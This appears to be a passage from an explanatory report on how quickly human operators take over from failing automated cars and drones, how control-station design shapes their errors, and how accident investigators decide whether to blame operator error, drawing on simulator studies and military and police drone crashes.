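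The fastest times in that range come from tasks such as braking for a sudden red stop sign, which took participants in one experiment 0.87 seconds. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds, presumably because they had no reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends on how quickly people choose to respond as well as how quickly they can. Times from urgent situations are a better measure of how quickly people can respond. They averaged 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency.

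Studies that compared two conditions directly give the best evidence of what speeds people up or slows them down.

| Condition | Compared with | Change in average takeover time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget | Short time budget | +1.35 |
| Holding a device | Hands free | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 |
| Other traffic | No traffic | +0.49 |
| Visual task, hands free | No other task | +0.29 |
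| Takeover that the driver can anticipate | Unexpected takeover | −0.54 |
| Alert that requests a takeover | No alert | −0.58 |
| Second takeover | First takeover | −1.00 |
| Alert by sound or vibration | Visual alert only | −1.41 |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. For example, drivers who faced a complicated decision appeared to respond faster than those who only had to keep the car in its lane, but the experimenters had usually made the complicated situations more urgent.

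The effect of practice may be the most worrying finding for operators of unmanned vehicles. Drivers who have just had one takeover are one second faster at the next, but an operator's first real engine failure is like a driver's first takeover, and the operator may never face another. The large effect of sound and vibration also matters for control stations, because an operator who is looking at the wrong screen can still hear an alarm.

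Takeovers in real cars appear to be faster. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, with an overall average of 1.14 seconds and averages for individual manufacturers from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a distracted owner or someone supervising several drones would take over.

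Unlike a remote operator, a driver can feel the car swerve and look around. The driver also usually knows to brake or steer around an obstacle, whereas a drone operator may have to diagnose a fault inside the machine from a line of text. The simulator times therefore seem a reasonable lower limit for most remote operators, although the simulator studies did not include any.

Takeover time also excludes the vehicle's response, because the measurement ends when the driver first acts. In many studies, turning the steering wheel by two degrees counts as acting. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers needed at least four seconds after that first action to keep collisions below the limit the researchers had set. Adding this to the average takeover time gives nearly seven seconds, which is about the time budget that many experiments use. A longer budget helps up to a point. When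 one group of researchers raised it from 3 to 7 to 11 seconds, drivers' average takeover time rose from 2.07 to 2.98 to 3.47 seconds, so they used only a small part of the extra time before acting. Drivers may also mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

### Why an average does not show how many are too late

A report that gives only the average response time can hide a large difference in how many operators act too late. Suppose two groups of operators both take 3 seconds on average to act, and the last useful moment is 5 seconds after the warning. The spread of their times, measured by the standard deviation, is 0.5 seconds in the first group and 1.5 seconds in the second. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for response times and has a long tail of slow responses, fewer than one operator in a thousand is too late in the first group, compared with about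 94 in a thousand in the second.

Real takeover times do have such a tail. In one experiment with a ten-second budget, half the drivers responded within 3.5 seconds, but the slowest took 6.7. In another, drivers were reading when the request came, and the older ones took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. On the same log-normal assumption, about 8 percent of these older drivers would still not have touched the controls after seven seconds. If the car needed two of those seconds to get out of danger, they would have had to act within five, and about 29 percent would have failed to do so, even though the average is below five seconds.

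Conditions that slow drivers' takeovers tend to make takeover times more variable as well. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average takeover time and its standard deviation, so a distracting task can increase the number of very slow responses by more than the change in the average suggests. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the same team, point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. To prevent them, a designer needs to know how long the slowest one in a hundred or one in a thousand takeovers take, and a typical study of about 20 participants cannot measure that.

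Average response times also look better than they should because a person who never responds has no response time. Unless researchers count such people separately, the average leaves out the worst failures.

### Nine seconds over West Bridgford

On 1 June 2026 a police pilot in West Bridgford, Nottinghamshire, was searching for suspects with a DJI Matrice 300, a 7.2-kilogram four-rotor drone. About four minutes after take-off, at around 4:23 am, the controller displayed an instruction to land and check the sleeves that lock the folding motor arms. According to UKNIP's *Police Drone Plunges 380ft onto Residential Street in Nottinghamshire* (2026), an account of the AAIB's investigation, the drone was then about 380 feet (116 metres) up and 355 metres from the pilot, who started to bring it back. Nine seconds later the controller displayed more warnings, including a propulsion system fault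 and an instruction to make a forced landing. The pilot looked up and saw the drone falling. It crashed on a residential street without hurting anyone.

The rear right arm had folded in flight, so the pilot had at most nine seconds to prevent the crash. The drone could not have landed in that time at any ordinary speed. Descending vertically at 5 metres per second would have taken 23 seconds. Flying back at 20 metres per second would have taken 18 seconds, plus 23 for the descent if the pilot had waited until the drone was overhead. Descending on the way back would have reduced the total to 23 seconds, still more than twice the time available.

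To land within nine seconds, the drone would have had to descend at an average of 13 metres per second from the instant the warning appeared. If the pilot had needed three seconds to read the message and respond, the drone would have had to descend at 19 metres per second in the remaining six. Another account of the investigation by UKNIP (2026) reports that the broken drone was falling at that same speed, 3,740 feet per minute, when it was about 250 feet above the ground.

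A faster decision would have changed little. With a three-second response and an immediate descent at 5 metres per second, the drone would still have been 86 metres up when the arm gave way, and it would have fallen on whatever was below. The pilot also could not tell from the warning that the deadline was nine seconds and not several minutes, and "Land and check" reads like an instruction to come back soon.

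The useful time to intervene was before take-off. Three of the four locking collars were secure, and the manufacturer attributed the unsecured fourth to incorrect installation of the arm. The pilot had set the arms in position at the start of his shift, but the checklist did not require a check of the locks before each flight. This was a known weakness of the model. AAIB's *DJI Matrice M300* (2022) reports an earlier case in which the same arm folded just after launch, leaving the operator hardly any time to intervene. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident DJI Matrice 300 unreg., Tuesday 17 August 2021* records that a Gloucestershire police Matrice 300 became unresponsive as it returned to its landing site in August 2021, possibly because an arm was not locked.

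Other drone pilots have had even less time. Police Professional's *Crash warning issued over police drones* reports that a Matrice 210 flown by Norfolk police fell one second after its pilot was warned. When a motor failed on another Matrice 210 at 300 feet in March 2019, the fall took an estimated five seconds, and the pilot shouted to people below to look out and move (AAIB, 2020). That was probably the best use of the time, since it was too late to save the drone but a warning could still save a bystander.

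### When taking over causes the accident

The time-budget condition assumes that the operator's action helps, but sometimes a vehicle is flying safely until the operator takes control. In August 2025, the pilot of an Ultra Mk2, a fixed-wing drone, watched it fly automatic circuits at Llanbedr Airfield in Wales and took manual control to practise. According to the AAIB, on the second approach the pilot made a correction during the turn towards the runway, and the left wing dropped sharply. The aircraft did not respond to further commands and spiralled into the ground.

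A pilot made a similar choice in December 2025 near Willington in County Durham. A drone searching for a missing person at night ran low on battery and began to return home automatically. According to AAIB (2026), the pilot cancelled the return and flew by hand, and the drone then collided with something. The automatic return might have failed too, and the pilot may have had a good reason to cancel it. Both summaries rely largely on what the person in charge of the aircraft reported, and the AAIB warns that it cannot vouch for their accuracy.

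In other cases the automation runs into trouble first, and a person takes over too late. A Tekever AR3, which takes off vertically and then flies on its wings, stalled during a transition between the two modes at Aberporth in Wales in April 2026. AAIB (2026) records that an observer tried to intervene remotely. Such an aircraft is slow and often low during the transition, so even someone watching closely has little time to take over.

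### Remote driving and remote advice

Remote operators work with driverless cars in two ways. In remote driving, the operator controls the car directly through a video link. In remote advice, the car sends the operator a query, such as whether it may cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry. The operator answers it or suggests a path, which the car can reject if its sensors show that the way is blocked.

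Neither arrangement is fast enough for emergency braking. At 50 km/h, a car covers 38 metres during an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. A link delay of 0.3 seconds adds 4 metres, and hard braking on a dry road takes about another 14. The total is about 56 metres, so a remote person could not stop the car in time for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead.

When a car has stopped in a safe place to wait for help, remote staff have almost unlimited time, so the danger is a wrong answer rather than a late one. An adviser who sees a few camera pictures of a junction has not watched the traffic build up, and may misread a signal or overlook a barrier. If the car acts on the answer, it may drive into a situation it had correctly stopped for. A remote driver can make the same misjudgement and must also steer despite the connection delay. Staff have less time if the car has stopped somewhere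 dangerous, such as on a railway crossing.

The distinction between remote driving and remote advice affects what an accident report can establish. If a remote driver hits a fence, the control log shows who was steering. With remote advice, investigators need the car's request, the images the adviser saw and the adviser's answer, with the time of each. Without these records, they may mistake bad advice for a software failure, or blame the adviser when the software misused good advice.

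Remote operation of ships also combines direct and supervisory control. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes two roles under supervisory control. A backup operator monitors the incoming information and decides whether to take over, while a standby operator waits for a takeover request. The backup operator can catch a fault the system has not detected, but only by staying alert for hours. The standby operator depends entirely on the system to detect its own failure. The review finds that unsafe human control actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. This conclusion rests more on studies of how remote operation could go wrong than on accident records, and crewless ships have so far had few accidents.

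### The vehicles that operators save

Operators sometimes prevent an accident when a vehicle starts to fail. For example, a drone pilot may notice a weak battery and land early, or a supervisor may see a self-driving car hesitate at roadworks and guide it round them. Accident files cover only cases with damage or injury, so they omit these interventions, and percentages calculated from them can be badly misleading.

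Two fleets can have the same accident record even if their operators differ greatly in how often they save a vehicle after a fault. In an invented example, one fleet has 1,000 serious faults, and a competent operator could save the vehicle in 960 of these cases. Its operators save 900 vehicles and lose 100, including 60 that they could have saved. A second fleet has only 100 serious faults, 60 of them recoverable, and its operators lose every vehicle. Investigators examine 100 crashes in each fleet and attribute 60 percent to operator error, although the first group of operators saved 94 percent of the vehicles that could be saved and the second group saved none.

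Some successful interventions are still recorded as accidents because they protect people but damage or destroy the vehicle. AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J, UAS registration N-A* (2026) describes a drone that left its permitted area because of a navigation fault. The team waited until it was over safe ground and then deliberately ended the flight. This worked as intended, but the event still counted as an accident because the drone was wrecked.

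Voluntary reports fill part of the gap. CHIRP, a British charity, runs a confidential reporting system for aviation and deletes reporters' personal details once a report is complete, which makes it easier to admit a mistake that caused no damage. Its drone bulletin *Drones/UAS Edition DUASFB 16* (June 2026) includes a report titled "I forgot my Drone was in the Sky". Such reports can explain how a lapse happened and how somebody recovered from it, but they cannot be used to calculate a success rate because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

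UKNIP reports that police forces in England and Wales made 82,624 drone flights with 1,326 pilots in the 12 months to 31 May 2026. Dividing crashes by flights would give the crash rate, but working out how often pilots safely landed a drone that had developed a fault requires a count of faults.

The 1,143 takeovers from car manufacturers come closer, because the companies recorded them whether or not the car crashed. But a test driver may take over out of caution when the software would have coped, and engineers could only find out by replaying the situation in a simulator without the driver's input. The equivalent for drones would be control-station logs of every serious alert on every flight, with the time of the operator's first command and the outcome. Researchers can also create faults in a simulator, where they know the total number and can count how many the operators recover from,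 though volunteers in such a study may well expect something to fail.

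## How control stations and automatic landing change operators' errors

The design of a control station affects which mistakes its operators make and how quickly they respond. If two neighbouring levers look alike, an operator will eventually pull the wrong one. Investigators may then attribute the accident to that mistake, although a different layout would have made the mistake very unlikely.

### Control reversal

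External pilots must reverse left and right when an aircraft flies towards them to land, because the hand-held controller works as if they were sitting in the aircraft. If the approaching aircraft drifts to the pilot's left, the pilot should push the stick left but may instinctively push it right, which sends the aircraft further off course. The natural response to a growing error is to push harder. In the crossover model, every correction now adds to the error. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a crossover frequency of only 1 radian per second, the drift would double about every 0.9 seconds, growing from two metres to eight in under two seconds. Once the aircraft has passed the pilot, the controls match the pilot's view again, so the pilot may have to stop reversing left and right in the middle of a landing.

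In his 2004 review, Williams found landing errors by the external pilot in 7 of the 15 Hunter accidents that involved human factors, and take-off errors in another 3. The Navy and Marine Corps also used external pilots for the Pioneer, a smaller drone. Landing errors occurred in 46 of its 68 human-factors accidents, and take-off errors in 7. Landing errors accounted for similar shares of all recorded accidents with the two aircraft, 22 percent for the Hunter and 19 percent for the Pioneer.

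Nobody knows how many of these errors came from control reversal. Williams considers it at least part of the explanation, but the Navy's descriptions were too brief to distinguish it from gusts or a misjudged height. Some Pioneers also landed on ships by flying into a net, which would be difficult with any controls.

*Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) describes three alternative controllers that Quigley, Goodrich and Beard tested. One was a hand-held model of the aircraft, which the pilot tilted to make the real aircraft tilt the same way. It gave the fastest response but did not solve the reversal of left and right. A screen that showed the aircraft from behind kept left and right consistent, but pilots had to keep refocusing between the screen and the sky. Spoken commands such as "go north" also avoided the problem, but the voice system was less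 responsive and less reliable. Many manufacturers instead have an autopilot or a pilot inside the ground station land the aircraft.

### The early Predator station

The Air Force's Predator, or MQ-1, avoided control reversal because its pilot sat in a ground station with a joystick, rudder pedals and the view from a forward-looking camera. But the station of the early 2000s had many faults, which Williams lists from an Air Force review by Anthony Tvaryanas.

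The camera showed only 30 degrees of the view ahead, or 15 degrees to each side. In a crosswind, an aircraft has to point partly into the wind to fly straight towards a runway. At 70 knots in an 18-knot crosswind, it has to point about 15 degrees into the wind, which would put the runway at the edge of the picture.

A pilot might need to switch off the autopilot quickly, because it could command extreme manoeuvres that risked overstressing the aircraft. But switching it off meant going through four menus, which took about seven seconds on average. At 70 knots, the aircraft would fly 250 metres in that time. The pilot could not override the autopilot with the joystick, which had no effect while the autopilot was on. The head-up display, which overlays flight data on the camera picture, did not show whether the autopilot was on.

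Other faults made it easy to give the wrong command. One pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight. Pilots also noted that the key sequence for controlling the lights was almost the same as the one for cutting off the engine. An investigator could correctly record either slip as a pilot's mistake, but the designers had made a dangerous command easy to enter in place of an ordinary one. Tvaryanas's review found that investigators discussed interface problems in 89 percent of Predator accidents and named them as a cause in 44 percent of those.

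### What later stations changed

By 2004 the Air Force was working on a new head-up display modelled on those in fighter aircraft, though it left some known problems unsolved. In *Birds of Prey*, Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues (2007) compared the first 15 Class A Predator mishaps, from fiscal years 1997 to 2003, with the next 15, from 2004 to 2006, to see how the causes had changed.

Investigators attributed 6 mishaps in the earlier group to operator error, and in 4 of them also named an equipment interface problem as a cause. In the later group, they named equipment as a cause in only 3 of 11 operator-error mishaps, but interface problems were still a cause or a major contributing factor in almost half of the later mishaps.

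Better stations may explain part of this change, but the crews changed too. The number of Predator crews more than doubled, and new pilots had less experience than earlier ones. All the Class A landing mishaps happened in the later period, and most were bounced landings. Nullmeyer and colleagues still listed control delay, the narrow camera view and the software interface among the main threats to crews during landing.

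A crash in 2020 involved another old problem, a pilot mixing up two levers. On 25 June an MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, took off from Hancock Field in New York for a training flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Mixed Up MQ-9 Controls in June 2020 Crash*, the pilot meant to push the flap lever forward but pulled the condition lever back, and the engine lost all power about seven seconds after liftoff. Stars and Stripes' *Gone in 65 seconds* reports that the condition lever, which controls the fuel valve and the propeller blades, sits next to the flap lever and had no safety guard. The pilot then mixed up the levers again and pulled the flap lever fully back, which pushed the aircraft down when it needed to glide. It hit the ground 21 seconds after losing power.

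The pilot and the sensor operator were qualified, rested and experienced. According to Aviation Safety Network, the president of the investigation board found that the pilot caused the accident by confusing the levers, and that the console's design contributed substantially. Stars and Stripes put only "pilot error" in its headline. Tvaryanas had criticised unprotected critical commands in the Predator station 16 years earlier, and in 2006 a condition lever had already cut off the fuel to a border-patrol Predator B near Nogales, Arizona.

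### The Shadow engine-kill accident

Control of an unmanned aircraft often passes from one station to another during a flight, because each station or external pilot has a limited range. Williams describes how a handover wrecked an Army Shadow:

1. The automatic landing system failed on a first Shadow, and the resulting accident damaged its antenna.
2. The crew in the ground station commanded its engine to stop, but the aircraft did not receive the command.
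3. The station's software kept the command active while it waited for an acknowledgement.
4. The same station then took over a second Shadow, which was already approaching to land. Its crew did not complete every item on the handover checklist.
5. The display gave no clear indication that the earlier command was still active.
6. The second Shadow received the command, its engine stopped, and it crashed.

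Williams classed the accident as both a procedural error and a display design problem. The software also seems to have had a deeper fault, because a command meant for one aircraft could reach whichever aircraft the station controlled next. If the designers had tied each command to a particular aircraft, the missed checklist items would probably have done no harm. An investigator who checked only whether the crew had followed the checklist would have recorded operator error despite the software fault.

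### Why handovers are hazardous

When a new station takes control, the positions of its switches and levers become commands to the aircraft, even if no one chose them. During a test of an Altair, a relative of the Predator B, in July 2004, the left pilot console failed and the crew switched to the right one. According to Williams, observers thought a fuel switch on the right console was in the wrong position, and the engine shut down as the console came online. The aircraft was high enough for the pilot to restart the engine. In another case, a Predator crew carried out the handover steps in the wrong order, which turned off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable, and it dived into the ground.

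A pilot who takes over control also has not seen what happened before the handover. A maintenance worker once turned off a Hunter's autopilot and forgot to turn it back on. The external pilot was flying by hand and so had no reason to notice. The pilot in the ground station then took over and set the course with knobs that worked only with the autopilot on. He did not expect the autopilot to be off, did not notice the aircraft descending, and could not save it.

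These problems continued in later stations. In November 2015 an MQ-9 Reaper's starter-generator failed about 80 minutes into a flight over the US Central Command area. Aerotech News reports that the crew asked a nearby launch and recovery crew, which specialises in take-offs and landings, to take command. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Failure to Calibrate*, the second crew had not calibrated its station for an MQ-9. When it tried to take control, the aircraft went into reverse thrust, stalled and lost height. All three of the aircraft's flight control units failed, and the U.S. Air Force investigation found that the original pilot then had to guide it into the ground in an unpopulated area.

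A badly configured station can cause the same trouble without a handover. In December 2012 a Reaper pilot in Nevada turned off the autopilot's altitude hold with the throttle slightly back from full forward. According to the U.S. Air Force report, a configuration error made this throttle position command reverse thrust. The error had gone unnoticed while the autopilot was holding altitude. The pilot thought the engine was faulty and turned back, but let the aircraft slow until it stalled.

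Williams proposed linking the two stations so that all their settings match before control passes. This could have caught the Altair's mismatched fuel switch, but it would not have revealed the Hunter's disabled autopilot, because that fault was in the aircraft. In the 2015 accident, comparing lever positions might not have been enough either, because the same position can mean different thrust on two stations with different calibrations. A reliable check would have to compare the commands each station would send.

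### The Hunter and the Shadow

The Hunter, which is landed by eye, and the Shadow, which lands automatically, allow a rough comparison of the two methods. Williams took both sets of accidents from the same Army database, which he searched up to June 2004. An accident can appear in more than one row of the table.

| | Hunter | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off and landing | External pilot | Launcher and automatic landing system |
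| Accidents | 32 | 24 |
| Human factors | 15 (47%) | 5 (21%) |
| Landing errors by the external pilot | 7 (22%) | Does not apply |
| Take-off errors by the external pilot | 3 (9%) | Does not apply |
| Failures of the automatic landing system | Does not apply | 6 (25%) |
| Other aircraft failures | 16 (50%) | 10 (42%) |

Human factors played a part in 21 percent of the Shadow's accidents, less than half the Hunter's share. Take-off and landing errors by the Hunter's external pilots, which contributed to ten accidents, account for nearly all of the difference. Without those accidents, the Hunter's share would be 5 of 22, or 23 percent.

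The automatic landing system failed in a quarter of the Shadow's accidents, while external pilots made landing errors in 22 percent of the Hunter's. Automation therefore seems to have moved many landing accidents from human factors to equipment failure without reducing their share of the total. The people who designed and tested the landing system may also have made mistakes, but Williams counted its failures separately from human factors.

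Comparing two different aircraft cannot prove that automatic landing caused the difference. The Hunter weighs almost five times as much as the Shadow and has two engines. The aircraft also had different control stations, and their crews may have differed in training and experience. The figures are shares of accidents, so the human-factors share can be lower for one aircraft simply because its equipment fails more often. Williams doesn't give the number of landings for either aircraft, so the failure rates per landing are unknown. The samples are also small. If the true human-factors shares were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twenty.

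### Aircraft that switched to automatic landing

An aircraft type that changes from manual to automatic landing makes a better test, because the airframe stays much the same. The Reaper is the obvious candidate. Its pilots landed it by hand for years and had trouble doing so. In *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps*, a master's thesis by an Air Force major, Taranto (2013) found that 13 of 19 Reaper mishaps involving human error in fiscal years 2006 to 2011 happened during landing.

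The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing* reports that the Reaper's automatic take-off and landing system passed its tests in October 2020, including landings in heavy crosswinds and after a lost link. Bernard's *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability* reports that an attack squadron first used the system on a training flight in August 2021. The pilot activates a planned profile and then monitors it.

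None of these accounts gives a landing accident rate before and after the change. A marketing director at the manufacturer, General Atomics, told FlightGlobal that automating take-off and landing has been proven to reduce the possibility of human error. This is plausible for errors in manual control, because many mishaps happened during manual landings. But the claim comes from the seller, and the quoted remarks include no supporting figures.

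A comparison of the Reaper before and after 2021 would also have to allow for other changes. Reapers used to need a launch and recovery crew wherever they landed. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* describes a later test in which the crew landed the aircraft through a satellite link, which removes one handover. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that students now train for this, and that a human crew must still ensure flight safety. If the automatic system fails just before touchdown, that crew has to respond despite an effective delay of around 0.8 seconds, with nobody beside the runway to help. They may also have had little recent practice at landing by hand.

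Automation also brings errors that people make long before the landing. The Global Hawk, a large Air Force reconnaissance drone, follows a programmed plan from take-off to landing, which planners need three to five weeks to write and validate. One Global Hawk landed at an alternate airport because of a temperature problem. The crew did not know that the plan set a taxi speed of 155 knots. When they told the aircraft to taxi, it accelerated towards that speed and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. Williams explains that the planning software inserted this speed whenever two successive points on the route differed enough in altitude. Its developers had not expected that to happen between two points on the ground.

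A Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, crashed in November 2000 after ground handling damaged its antennas. It was hovering at 500 feet, but its altimeter showed 2 feet. When it received the command to land, it descended 2 feet and shut down its engine, as it was designed to do after touchdown. The command to land was reasonable, and manual landing skills would not have helped once the engine had stopped.

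### One control station, two aircraft

Taranto tried to find out whether the aircraft or the control station has more influence on human error. The Air Force flew both the Predator and the Reaper from the same kind of station, although the Reaper's maximum take-off weight is more than four times the Predator's. If the aircraft strongly influenced the errors, a crew's errors should help to predict which aircraft they were flying.

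Taranto began with 149 mishaps of Classes A to C from fiscal years 2006 to 2011. Human error was involved in 88 of them, 69 with the Predator and 19 with the Reaper. Investigators had sorted the errors using HFACS. He then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a mishap changes the odds that the aircraft was a Predator. The more detailed of his two models amounts to

odds of Predator against Reaper ∝ (3.9^M × 6.0^E) / (10.2^G × 3.2^C)

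Each letter is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. M means the mishap was related to logistics or maintenance, E that it happened en route, G that it happened during ground operations, and C that investigators cited the organisation's climate, such as its culture or policies. The odds that the aircraft was a Predator are thus about 24 times as high for a maintenance mishap en route as for an operational mishap during landing.

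Organisational climate was the only HFACS category that remained in this model, and none remained in the simpler one. No type of unsafe act by the crew therefore helped to distinguish the aircraft in either model. Taranto concluded that standards for human performance should depend mainly on the control station rather than the aircraft.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. When Taranto tested the models on mishaps he had held back, they correctly classified every Predator mishap but only one of the four Reaper mishaps in each of three tests. Their overall accuracy was 75 to 81 percent. Guessing "Predator" for all 88 mishaps would have been 78 percent accurate.

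With only 19 Reaper mishaps, the study could easily have missed a real difference in crew errors. Landing accounted for 68 percent of the Reaper's mishaps, compared with 35 percent of the Predator's. Because the models included the phase of flight, they may have hidden differences in errors that occur mainly during landing.

Even if crews did make the same errors with both aircraft, the station might not be the reason, because the crews also belonged to the same service and many had similar training and missions. Taranto did not examine the station's design or compare it with another station. A simulator experiment could compare two stations by assigning crews to them at random, giving every crew the same aircraft and the same failures, and counting their errors.

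## How an investigation arrives at operator error

Investigators choose the cause of an accident months after the crash, working from incomplete evidence and already knowing how the flight ended. The loss of the Ellsworth crew's Reaper in August 2025 is a good case to follow because the public report gives the timing of much of the sequence to the second.

### From a dead engine to a damaged wire

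After a serious accident, a military unit reports the loss up its chain of command, secures the recordings and sends the crew for blood and urine tests. In the Air Force, a safety investigation normally comes first, and a separate accident investigation board then writes the public report.

On 1 December 2025, three months after this Reaper crashed, a senior officer appointed a colonel to lead the investigation board, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. The colonel had a legal adviser, a Reaper pilot, a maintenance specialist and a recorder. He signed the report on 6 August 2026.

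The board had the aircraft's data logs, which the manufacturer, General Atomics, analysed, and the testimony of the people in the control station. The board could not examine the wreckage because US forces had destroyed it where it landed.

| Time after the engine failed | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fuel flow jumps and engine torque drops to zero | Data log |
| 5 seconds | The aircraft tries to restart the engine automatically | Data log |
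| 5 min 46 s | Second automatic restart attempt | Data log |
| 6 min 51 s | The crew tries a manual restart | Data log |
| Later in the descent | The crew tries a second manual restart, which the checklist did not require | Testimony |
| After that | A liaison officer tells the crew to attempt a soft landing | Testimony |
| Below 2,000 feet | The crew loses the link and disables the command link | Testimony |

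The board ruled out other explanations because the tanks still held fuel, the control surfaces had responded to every command, and the weather was calm. That left a problem with the supply of fuel to the engine. When General Atomics suddenly closed a fuel shutoff valve in its laboratory, the flow spiked and then fell as it had in flight. That valve should close only when the crew commands the engine to stop. The company also knew of cases in which a wire inside the fuel control unit had rubbed against the casing, and the engine's maker, Honeywell, had once seen a wire in such a unit short and spark. The board concluded that a chafed wire had probably sent a stray voltage to the valve and closed it.

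This evidence is reasonable but indirect. The report is also inconsistent about the fuel flow, which settles at 235 pounds an hour after the spike in the summary but falls to zero in the analysis. The laboratory test reproduced the fall to zero. However, both companies supplied evidence that pointed to hardware they had built or serviced, which makes it more believable.

The wire is also why the board did not blame the crew for failing to restart the engine. If a stray voltage was holding the valve shut, no restart could have worked, however quickly the crew tried it. White reports that the crew could not have saved the aircraft. If the engine could have been relit, the board would have had to ask whether nearly seven minutes was too long to wait before the first manual attempt. The crew had a reason for the delay, since they were working through the engine-failure checklist first.

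The report contains several details that could suggest operator error. The pilot had just taken over so that a colleague could go to the toilet. The month before, he or she had passed an emergency-procedures exam but was marked down for task prioritisation and crew coordination. During the descent the aircraft flew so close to its stall speed that the stall protection came on twice. Nobody had told the crew that this was the first flight with a newly installed engine. None of this could have caused a fuel valve to close, but it could have looked damning if the mechanical fault had been less obvious.

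The board also listed three relevant factors from HFACS, the classification system for human causes: automation that created a hazard, inadequate planning or briefing, and unclear guidance. It gave the standard definition of each without saying which facts it was based on, and elsewhere it found no evidence that planning had played a part. Researchers could therefore count this accident as involving human factors, but would not count it as operator error.

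Boards have also attributed losses to hardware when the crew had much less time. A U.S. Air Force report describes a Reaper that hit the ground in November 2023, 44 seconds after take-off and about 30 seconds after its engine began to lose torque. The board attributed that loss to an undetermined mechanical failure in the fuel control unit, the same component as in 2025.

### Who investigates, and how sure they must be

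An Air Force accident investigation board is a legal inquiry that produces a public report and preserves evidence for lawsuits, claims and disciplinary action. Its president names a cause by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning it is more likely than not. Each uncertain step in the reasoning makes that standard harder to meet. If there is a 70 percent chance that the valve closed by itself, and a 70 percent chance that a chafed wire was the reason if it did, the wire explanation is only 49 percent likely and fails the test. In the early 2010s boards had to find a cause by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, so a board today could name a cause in a doubtful case where an earlier board could not.

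The separate safety investigation exists only to prevent another accident. Its investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the military treats the witnesses' statements and the investigators' analysis as privileged. A pilot who skipped a checklist can admit it to them without providing evidence for a disciplinary hearing. The same pilot has good reason to say less to the accident investigation board, so the board's public report may be less candid. US law reduces this problem somewhat, because nobody can use the board president's opinion about the cause as evidence in a civil or criminal case.

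The command that operates the aircraft also appoints the board and approves its report. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025), the deputy commander of Air Combat Command certified that the report on a Reaper lost in the Mediterranean in December 2024 complied with the rules when he approved it. That certification concerns procedure, and a report that follows every rule can still name the wrong cause.

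The Army also separates safety investigations from legal ones. Its safety centre sends a team to the most serious accidents, and local boards handle most of the rest. Both ask what happened, what caused it and what to do about it. They also look for the inadequacy behind each human error, so they can report both an operator's mistake and a weak procedure behind it. A board investigating an accident with a cheap drone may have little time to look for such inadequacies.

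The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates civil accidents in the United States. Congress requires it to determine the "probable cause" but sets no numerical threshold for "probable". The NTSB invites companies and agencies with technical knowledge to help establish the facts as parties to the investigation, but it does the analysis alone. Its reports end with a statement of probable cause, often followed by short coded findings. For instance, after a drone collided with a helicopter in controlled airspace, the NTSB named the drone operator's failure to stay within the limits of his authorisation as the probable cause. The findings include "Decision making/judgment" for both pilots.

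Britain's AAIB works under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for accident investigations published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Readers may still use a report to assign blame, and in *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014) England's Court of Appeal allowed an AAIB report as evidence in a claim for damages.

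| Investigation | Purpose | Certainty needed to name a cause | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force accident investigation board | Public account, and evidence for claims and discipline | More likely than not | Anyone |
| Air Force safety investigation | Prevention | No legal standard of proof | People with an official safety role |
| Army safety investigation | Prevention | No legal standard of proof | Mostly the Army |
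| NTSB | Prevention | "Probable", with no percentage | Anyone |
| AAIB | Prevention | No legal standard of proof | Anyone |

Two competent bodies can agree on the facts and still stress different failures. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, D.C., killing 67 people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army identifies systemic failures behind D.C. midair collision* (2026), the Army's report largely supports the NTSB's conclusions. But the NTSB concentrated on years of warning signs that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had missed, while the Army emphasised that the controller in the tower could have prevented the crash, though it also admitted its own failings. The Army had not published the report by early October 2026, so outsiders could hardly check whether that emphasis was fair.

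### Could a competent operator have saved it?

Before investigators can call a failed recovery an operator error, they have to judge whether a competent operator could have saved the vehicle. To make this recoverability judgement, they compare the real operator with a hypothetical one. They decide how skilled the hypothetical operator is, which signs he or she could see, and when to start measuring the response time.

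Suppose a small amber light comes on at a drone's control station. An alarm sounds three seconds later, the screen shows what has failed one second after that, and two seconds later it is too late to act. Competent operators take 3 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and the long tail of slow responses described earlier. If investigators measure the response from the amber light, about 96 percent of competent operators would act in time. Although the operator who crashed did the same thing in each case, the figure falls to 59 percent if they measure from the alarm and 27 percent if they measure from the message on the screen.

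Investigators also have to decide what percentage is enough for a finding of operator error. Even at 27 percent, a competent operator *could* have saved the drone, so a board that uses "could" loosely will find operator error in almost any accident that someone might have prevented. It seems fairer to ask what most qualified operators *would* have done.

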